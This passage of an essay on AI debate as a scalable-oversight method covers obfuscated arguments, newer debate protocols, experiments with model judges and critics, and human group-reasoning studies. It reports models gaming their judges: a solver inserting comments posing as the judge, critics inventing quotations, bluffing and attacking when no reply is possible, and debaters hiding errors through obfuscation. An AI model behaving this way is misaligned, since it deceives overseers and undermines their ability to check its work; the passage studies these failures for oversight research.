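Uncertain evidence is harder to handle. Suppose the honest probability of an event is 98%, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score probabilities with a rule that penalizes confident mistakes heavily enough for the honest probability to score better on average.

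The argument for a true answer can also contain a false step. In the library example, the total of $4.2 million is right, but the supposedly full breakdown omits the e-book licences. If an opponent pointed out this flaw, the correct total would lose under strict rules. Debate therefore rewards true answers only when the argument for them is sound. A perfect debater would have listed the licences from the start, but a real one may know the right answer and still argue for it badly.

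### Obfuscated arguments

The most serious objection is that an able opponent may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the false step. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. For example, they ask whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has any prime factors other than itself. A quick mathematical test shows that it does, without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent that could tell which one for every X could find the factors, which is far beyond ordinary computers.

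The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works, and the two complaints may look alike to the judge. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would succeed, because the judge might learn that factoring is unusually hard. They worried more about physics arguments that offered no such clue.

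They also describe how a debater can hide an error. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks another claim, A, that seems as likely to be true as false. It then asserts that A is true and that F follows from A. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and an opponent that picks one at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw, so the false answer would nearly always win.

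Real debaters have limited computing power, so the PSPACE result doesn't protect them from this problem. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or would still hold with a few errors in it. Each of the main attempts to solve the problem since then has started from one of these two conditions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still treats the problem as open.

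### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023), the defender writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent reads it and points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. This prevents obfuscation because finding the flaw takes little more work than reading the argument. A dishonest debater who denied that RSA-2048 has factors would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which it can't do. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

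The method also allows for disagreement among people. Suppose a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one because of a methodological flaw. It estimates that 75% of human raters would agree about the flaw. If the opponent challenges this estimate, raters examine the study, and the defender wins when the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

The main assumption is that a complete, checkable argument exists and that the models can write it. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), an argument that people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the model itself can reach the answer in a few steps. Barnes and Christiano point out a similar difficulty with human experts, who are often justifiably confident because of long experience but couldn't write down an argument that a layperson could check at every step.

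### Estimating where the error might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, drop the requirement to write everything out and no longer require the opponent to find the false step. The defender, called the prover, splits its claim into parts. The opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts. The prover then picks a part to examine and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the prover gets the direction right, it earns a reward that depends on how large the estimator's error is. In the last round, human judgment determines whether the estimate was accurate.

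Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can reject the main claim by saying that exactly one part is false, while rating each part 90% likely to be true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the error again by splitting that part into ten, the next estimate is typically off by about one point. The prover therefore can't gain much from an error that it can't find either.

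An honest prover can win if it can answer every part correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only small doubts about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. For a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step could mean that one of them is certainly wrong. An estimator could therefore defeat a correct proof of this kind by slightly doubting every step. They accept this because their method can't tell correct but fragile arguments from obfuscated ones, and they would rather reject both.

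The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but the procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The size limit also grows quickly with the number of parts, as one factor in it is 512 for three parts and more than a billion for ten.

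The main theorem originally contained an error in its definition of stability. The researchers who found and corrected it then developed a simpler method with a stronger guarantee, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The opponent can either show that the defender's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the defender loses, or pick one part of the argument at random for closer examination.

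For example, suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would therefore find an error at least a quarter of the time. If the defender had said only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The opponent would then object that the argument is too sensitive.

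If settling each paper requires another debate of the same kind, and so on for three levels, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 190 runs, each ending in at most one human judgment, would catch it 95% of the time, while checking everything could take about 970,000. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this method works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

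Li and colleagues also proved that no method that uses human judgment only by asking questions can do much better. Fragile arguments therefore remain a problem for every debate of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical parts, where fragility is normal, and debate for the rest. Debate may not be necessary for arguments that tolerate a few errors. Li and colleagues explain that *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a way to check some of these with a single prover and no opponent.

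### Judges who accept the wrong step

All these methods depend on the judge being right about the last claim. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They suggested using several judges, selecting or training better ones, and identifying the kinds of questions that people judge badly.

A judge's high average accuracy may not be enough, because the debaters influence which step the judge sees. Suppose a judge would be right about 999 of the 1,000 steps in an honest argument. An opponent that knows which step the judge would get wrong can win every debate by steering it to that step. Training could encourage this judge exploitation, because the debaters learn from many verdicts. The honest side can try to explain the step, but that helps only if the judge understands and accepts the explanation.

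Judges don't always need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues describe an argument from advanced mathematics. Both debaters accept that an object fits a description and that only one object can fit it. If one debater then denies that the object is unique, a judge can see the mistake without knowing what the technical terms mean. They expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on this, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

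Training models to be convincing may also train them to deceive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but this could make deception worse, because the debaters could earn the reward by agreeing on the same lie and neither would gain by exposing it.

### Errors that both debaters share

An opponent can't expose an error that it also believes. Barnes and colleagues told judges to treat a claim as true if both debaters accepted it, which saves time but leaves shared errors unchallenged. Under this rule, if both debaters in the library example thought that staff, buildings and books were the only costs, the judge would have to accept the incomplete list.

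Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be equally strong, so that neither could tell lies the other couldn't refute. The easiest way to do this is to use the same model on both sides, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Using different models might reduce the number of shared mistakes, though it could give one side an advantage.

The zero-sum reward helps a little here, because a debater that discovers a shared error during training can win by pointing it out. But a reward can't supply facts that neither debater has. Barnes and Christiano were mainly concerned with models that withhold information from people. An error that neither debater recognizes is a separate problem, but it matters just as much to someone who needs the right budget.

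Training may also fail to produce honest debaters even if every premise is true. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so lying works again.

### Who does the reasoning

A debater that argues only to win can still take part in reasoned disagreement, because the five conditions don't depend on its motives. The 2018 version of debate, with the later addition of cross-examination, meets most of these conditions by design when the debaters choose different answers, though they may have nothing to discuss if they choose the same one. The opponent has to challenge a specific claim, the defender has to support that claim, and cross-examination holds both to what they said earlier.

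The debaters find reasons, but the judge determines whether those reasons affect the outcome. A judge who works out that 15 is 3 × 5 lets the arithmetic affect the verdict. If the judge simply preferred the more confident debater, the same good objection would have no effect. In training, the judge also shapes the reasons that debaters give later, because they learn to repeat whatever wins.

The newer methods avoid some obfuscated arguments by requiring less of the opponent, which makes them less like reasoned disagreement. An estimator can reject a claim without saying what is wrong with it. In Li and colleagues' method, the opponent can pick a paper at random, much as an auditor picks invoices. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that prover-estimator debate lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments in the original proposal. Neither method is a consistency filter, because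 the result can depend on a person's judgment of what a particular claim means. Both are closer to an audit, which may be the better way to catch errors in a long argument. But an audit doesn't always show what is wrong, and someone whose budget the estimator rejected might learn only that it probably contains a mistake.

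## Judged debate tested in experiments

In most early experiments with language, the debaters had a text that the judge could not read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used debates that people had written about reading-comprehension questions. According to *Arguing for the Truth*, judges of these debates, who saw only the arguments and some quoted excerpts, were significantly more accurate than judges who heard a single adviser, a setup called consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage in 2024 with language models as debaters. The same year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, tested older models on nine tasks, most of which hid nothing from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy, but it often did no better than letting the judge answer alone.

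### What hidden text tests

Suppose the judge in the library example can't open the town's accounts. If a debater quotes the line for e-book licences, and software confirms that the quotation is genuine, the judge has the missing fact without having to follow a difficult argument or spot a flaw in one. In effect, each side searched the accounts for lines the other would have left out. Experiments with hidden text therefore mainly test how well debaters retrieve evidence, and are less useful for showing whether they can expose bad reasoning.

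The 2024 results fit this explanation. When Kenton and colleagues hid an article from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though all of them did best when they could read the article. On questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, the effect depended on the judge. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-3.5 judged better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B did worse after a debate, probably because it was too weak to use the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, perhaps because it was as capable as the debaters and their arguments added little.

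Consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions an early AI judge that accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right in 90% of cases when the consultant argues for the right answer and in 10% when it argues for a wrong one, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing between two answers.

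For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge to be better calibrated, then trained a Llama model to debate. The judge saw only what the debaters chose to reveal. Its accuracy rose by four percentage points as the debaters got better at winning. Training consultants, which argue for an answer without an opponent, did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

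Letting the consultant choose which answer to defend also makes the comparison fairer. When Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024, judges found consultants about as convincing when they had chosen the wrong answer as when they had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued against the consultant, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

### Human judges who already have an opinion

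Irving and colleagues worried that people's existing beliefs would bias their verdicts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, and gave their verdicts before and after three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant. Experts had checked the study's 121 claims against journal articles. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played the debaters and the consultant, and the participants could question it.

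| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

People with mainstream views and sceptics both improved by about seven points after a debate. The difference between debate and consultancy was large for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

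When the consultant argued against a participant's first verdict, participants who had been wrong switched to the right verdict in 75% of sessions, while those who had been right switched to the wrong one in 51%. True cases were therefore more persuasive than false ones. Among participants with mainstream views, a right first verdict turned into a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, where an opponent argued the other side, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

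The debaters had reference sources that the participants didn't see, so some of the benefit may again have come from retrieving evidence. Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges on the COVID-19 claims and on claims about climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges with personas that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such personas.

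### A critic for an answer the judge can see

In their May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge and didn't force anyone to defend a false answer. A model writes a solution as the solver, and the same model, as the critic, reads it and decides whether to agree. The solver and critic then write two rounds of speeches, both writing at the same time in each round, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Consultancy works the same way without the critic.

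The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems. The logic tasks were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The last column of the table gives the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that weights the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

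| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

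The first three gains are well beyond chance, and the last two differences are not. The range for the larger Qwen pair comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt made the judge better at consultancy and so halved the advantage of debate, which means that the exact size of these gains shouldn't be taken too seriously. They don't depend entirely on the choice of score, though. In plain accuracy, the three successful pairs gained 7.6 to 10.9 points, according to a June update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*

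Debate helped mainly by making judges approve fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic could give the judge concrete evidence, such as an input on which the program fails or an example grid that the solver's rule doesn't reproduce. Adding a second consultant doubled the computation used in consultancy but provided more advocacy rather than an independent check, and it didn't close the gap with debate on code.

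### Which critics help which judges

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is without a critique. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just reporting them.

Self-critique is supposed to work because checking a solution is easier than producing one. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but classifying solutions with 76% to 91% accuracy. This advantage doesn't explain which pairs gained, because the two that gained nothing had it too. In those two pairs, the critic was not clearly better than the judge at checking. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by less than a point.

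For the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the successful pairs, judges had done so in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts. In the gpt-oss pair, the figure was 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. The judge apparently relied on the critic's opinion instead of continuing to check for itself.

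Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the data can't show whether either would be enough by itself. Five pairs is also a small sample, and two of the three successes came from logic puzzles that the judges could rarely solve alone.

The June update casts some doubt on whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 87.5% when the critic was right about a solution and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues now think that much of the benefit comes from the critic's better classifications and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" them.

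The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a judge can work through a solution and still reach the same verdict as the critic, and the figures on checking cover only correct verdicts. The drop in recall is also ambiguous, because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which the judge would also find hard. The critic and judge in every pair came from the same model family, so they probably share errors. Elasky and colleagues didn't compare good critiques with equally fluent bad ones, so nobody knows how much the verdicts depended on the reasons given and how much on which model gave those reasons.

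The update also added mathematics problems, where the choice of comparison matters a great deal. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and solver's defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

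All three judges did worse when the solver defended its solution (consultancy) than when they read the solution alone. Debate therefore beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pair, 74.6 to 68.2, even though the judge would have done as well without a debate. Only the larger Qwen pair did better with debate than the judge did alone. This problem is much smaller on code and logic. The Gemini judge, for instance, scored 71.9 with only the solution, 76.6 with a defence and 90.6 after a debate.

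One commenter on the update objected that the format isn't really adversarial debate, because the critic may agree with the solver, and compared it to a grader with some scaffolding. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial. They also didn't train the models, so the models had no chance to learn what the judge would accept.

### Training a solver with and without an opponent

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments in which models did train on the judge's verdicts. They compared their debate set-up, in which a solver and a critic split the judge's votes, with two alternatives, training the solver on the votes without a critic and training it on the correct answers.

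| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the two other methods, a modest gain of two points. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth about as well late in training as they had early on. This stability matters more than a slightly higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

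The solver trained without a critic learned crude tricks, writing comments into its solutions that posed as the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them later. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver that faced a critic didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

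Two simpler remedies did worse than the plain judge. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions. Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the later drop sharper.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes clumsily, writing in one case, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as it had without it. This is a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive might be much harder to change than one with a misleading prompt.

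Some of the delay in exploiting the judge could come from slower learning, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They also pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and counted several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the difference in peak accuracy look more certain than it is.

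### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge. In the first trials by Kenton and colleagues, the judge favoured long texts, so the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. This kept the game balanced but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

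Even with the limit, the critic became less honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, whether it was instructed to be an honest broker or to attack. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers, though these quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes.

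Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these arguments.

Another team had similar trouble in a concurrent experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems. Copies of Qwen3-30B served as solver and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The solver's accuracy rose during training, ending between the accuracy reached with consultancy and that reached by training on the correct answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language without finding a real fault. In a version with four turns, it first wrote that the solution appeared correct and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer respond.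 The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and using a stronger judge slowed this but didn't stop it.

The solver could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on which of several solutions to the same problem receives more reward. In a hypothetical case where the judge accepts 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it would reject most right solutions, but they would still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. The training signal fails only when right solutions stop receiving more reward than wrong ones. The experiment used a single random seed, so the result needs repeating.

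The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether debate protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues attribute this mainly to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, so the other team had to weaken it by cutting its reasoning short, and it had little left to learn except persuasion. The word limit looks at least as important, since the DeepMind critic also came to dominate the debate without one. The critic speaks last in both experiments, so that alone can't explain the difference.

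Persuading a judge of the truth seems to be hard even for a critic that is rewarded for it. In another test, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It had trouble convincing a judge that either resisted changing its verdict or changed it erratically.

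### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates them by selection. A model writes many outputs, and the procedure favours the ones that score best with the judge. Suppose there are N solutions, ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). If the software draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best, it ends up with the solution of rank r with probability

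(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top-ranked solution is chosen 18% of the time and a middle-ranked one about 0.03%. If the judge gives its highest scores to wrong solutions that look right, this selection lowers accuracy, as training can. The same method can select the critiques that most reduce the judge's approval.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning turned off, as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500. The 28 questions came from programming contests, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean.

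On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. A critic improved the selected solutions on all three tasks, but picking the most damaging critiques had no detectable benefit over using ordinary ones. In a follow-up comment on the post, a team member said that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the harshest critique mostly didn't. Averaging reduces noise in the judge's score, much as voting does in a set of answers.

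This conflicts with Kenton and colleagues, who report that a critic not trained alongside the solver worked no better than no critic. The difference probably comes from the method. Selection can only choose among things the model already writes, one question at a time, whereas training can teach the solver a trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge. A fixed critic can't adapt to such a trick. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selection can't reveal these general tricks. A test with 28 questions could also have missed a small benefit from better critiques.

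In one published example, the task was to find how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. Sonnet had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which happens to match the example in the problem. A weak critique tested the formula on several small cases, concluded each time that it was accidentally right, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. A strong critique tested it on two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and claimed the true value was 4, after which the judge's confidence fell to zero.

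Both the formula and the critique are wrong. The first step always reaches one of the two ends. After that, each attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so it takes four more steps on average, and the true value is 5. The judge reached the right verdict because of a specific, confident objection that identified a real failure but gave the wrong number. A judge that had checked the arithmetic would have noticed the error, but this one could answer only "yes" or "no".

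### When a reply to the critic helps

In a debate, the side under attack can answer. The experiments disagree about whether this is useful.

| Experiment | What the critic may do | Effect of further turns |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Must defend the opposite answer | None detected between one round and three |
| Elasky and colleagues, code and logic | May agree | None detected |
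| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, normal judge | Earns more by attacking | None detected |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026, weakened judge | Earns more by attacking | Higher accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment, code and grid puzzles | Must attack | Higher accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment, Lean proofs | Must attack | Lower accuracy |

In the three successful pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Elasky and colleagues suggest a procedure for labelling answers that uses less compute: a model answers, a critic checks the answer once, and the judge decides.

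Their critics were free to agree and seldom invented faults, so the solver had little to reply to. Most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong solutions, which a solver can't correct by defending itself. In Arcadia's tests, the critic was told never to concede, so it attacked every right solution, and a reply could undo some of the damage. The same goes for the bluffing critic and the weakened DeepMind judge. Letting the solver reply brought that judge's training results almost up to those of the normal judge with a critique alone. The replies were poorly argued and full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read them.

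The judge's ability to check a claim matters too. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, a capable judge can trace the program and needs no further arguments. A judge that can't do this may be swayed by whoever writes last. That could explain the Lean result, where replies raised the solver's chance of winning but lowered the accuracy of the selected proofs. Letting the solver reason more worked better on those proofs than adding a debate. However, the judge's reasoning doesn't fully explain whether replies help, because they still helped on the programming problems when Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason before deciding.

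None of these experiments tried cross-examination or the other structured forms of debate. The debaters mostly wrote ordinary speeches. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Elasky and colleagues also point out that speeches that don't affect a verdict might still be useful in training.

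A single critique followed by a verdict is closer to a referee's report than to a discussion. The critique can raise a specific objection, and the judge can decide on the merits, but the solver never has to rebut or concede anything. That is often enough for a program with a bug, because the objection settles the matter. The library budget is harder, because the e-book licences may come up only if the solver can reply to the objection about the sum.

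## How people argue, and how models differ

Model critics learn to bluff, model judges accept claims they haven't checked, and panels of models abandon correct answers held by only a minority. People do all of these things too, so to find out what is unique to models, we have to compare them with people in real arguments rather than with an ideal debate.

### Reasoning as a way to persuade

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that the function of reasoning is to persuade others and to judge whether others' arguments should persuade us. They start from evidence that reasoning often leads people to false beliefs and poor decisions. People mostly look for arguments that support what they already think, a tendency called confirmation bias, which would be a strange flaw in an ability meant to help individuals find the truth. People who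 expect to have to defend a decision also choose one that is easy to justify, even if another would be better, and Mercier and Sperber count this as evidence for their theory.

Confirmation bias can be useful in a group. If one person argues for a library budget of $4.2 million and another for $3.9 million, each can collect evidence for their own figure and leave the other person to find its faults. The theory also predicts that people put less effort into producing arguments than into evaluating them. Speakers can be lazy because objections will show them which arguments need more work, but careless listeners get misled. The theory therefore predicts that people reason worst alone or with people who agree with them, and best with people who disagree but also want the right answer.

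Critics object that nobody can observe what reasoning evolved to do. Success in groups also fits a rival theory, in which reasoning evolved to find the truth but works best when several people share the search for arguments and correct one another's errors. Deduction may even be a cultural skill learned from teachers. Another objection is that the experiments mix two abilities, judging whether premises are true and judging whether a conclusion follows from them. A comparison with models depends on whether people evaluate arguments well, which experiments can test without settling the evolutionary question.

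### One right answer in a group

The standard test is the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

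David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to 143 students in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998). Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% solved it. The others worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups solved it.

Majority voting could not have produced this result, because if each person has a 9% chance of being right, a majority of five is right less than 1% of the time. Even if every group had adopted the right answer whenever a member already had it, only about 40% of the groups would have succeeded, so some groups must have worked out the answer together. Later studies found smaller gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* cites one study with success rates of 9% alone and 50% in groups, and another with 20% alone and 63% in groups. It also notes that most participants in such studies come from rich Western countries.

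*Correct Me if I'm Wrong* describes an experiment with a problem about stabilising the climate. It included the equivalent of a no-peer control, in which people tried the problem twice alone. They did no better the second time, when 38% succeeded, compared with 75% of groups. Among pairs, 65% succeeded, but there were too few pairs to tell whether they did better than individuals.

A group might also adopt the right answer because the person who has it sounds sure. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014) with a puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that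 it can't be determined.

In an online experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer to a puzzle and then read one short argument for the right one, with no sign of how confident its author was. Of these, 39% switched, and nearly all of those who switched could explain why. People who had been more confident in the wrong answer were just as likely to switch. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle gave up the right answer after reading an argument for the wrong one.

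Trouche and colleagues then kept the same argument but changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer can't be determined, so the argument for "yes" was no longer valid. Only one of the 26 people who had the right answer accepted it, whereas 42% of those with the wrong answer had accepted the argument when it was valid. Since the argument was the same in both cases, this is strong evidence that the quality of the reasons decides the outcome. Neither Hao and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues made this comparison with models.

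The experimenters also had 98 students solve the original puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Among the 87 students in the analysis, the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups in which at least one member began with the right answer adopted it. In five of these groups, one person convinced others who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four, the most confident member did not have the right answer at first. Three more groups found the answer although no member had it at first. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two new puzzles alone. The correct answers to these differed, so a student who had only learned to say "yes" could not have solved both.

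These figures exclude one group that had a correct member. The group decided against "yes" because, it reasonably argued, some people, such as widowers, are neither clearly married nor clearly unmarried.

Arguments had an advantage here because Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems whose answers people can demonstrate to be correct. Even on such problems, confidence can outweigh argument. In a 1997 experiment they cite, pairs of people solved easy mathematics problems, and when the more confident partner was wrong, the pair adopted the wrong answer in 7 of 12 cases. On questions of perception or general knowledge, weighting each person's answer by confidence can reproduce the outcome of a discussion.

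People can also learn from one another without exchanging arguments. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced group discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions, and participants learned as much as people in ordinary groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information. Group success on the Wason task is therefore weaker evidence for the value of argument than it seems, though the auctions don't explain why an invalid argument failed to persuade people in the altered puzzle.

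Models seem to benefit from discussion much as people do when a problem's answer can be demonstrated. Discussion greatly improved models' answers to puzzles about knights and knaves, for example. On the broader questions that Hao and colleagues used, one correct peer among four made little difference to a copy of GPT-4o. Part of the contrast between people and models may therefore come from differences in the questions they were given.

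### People judge their own arguments gently

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Hugo Mercier tested the prediction that people examine other people's arguments more critically than their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated what they believed were other people's arguments about the same problems, but one of these was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had given minutes earlier. They rejected their own bad arguments more often than their good ones, so they weren't just rejecting anything they thought came from someone else.

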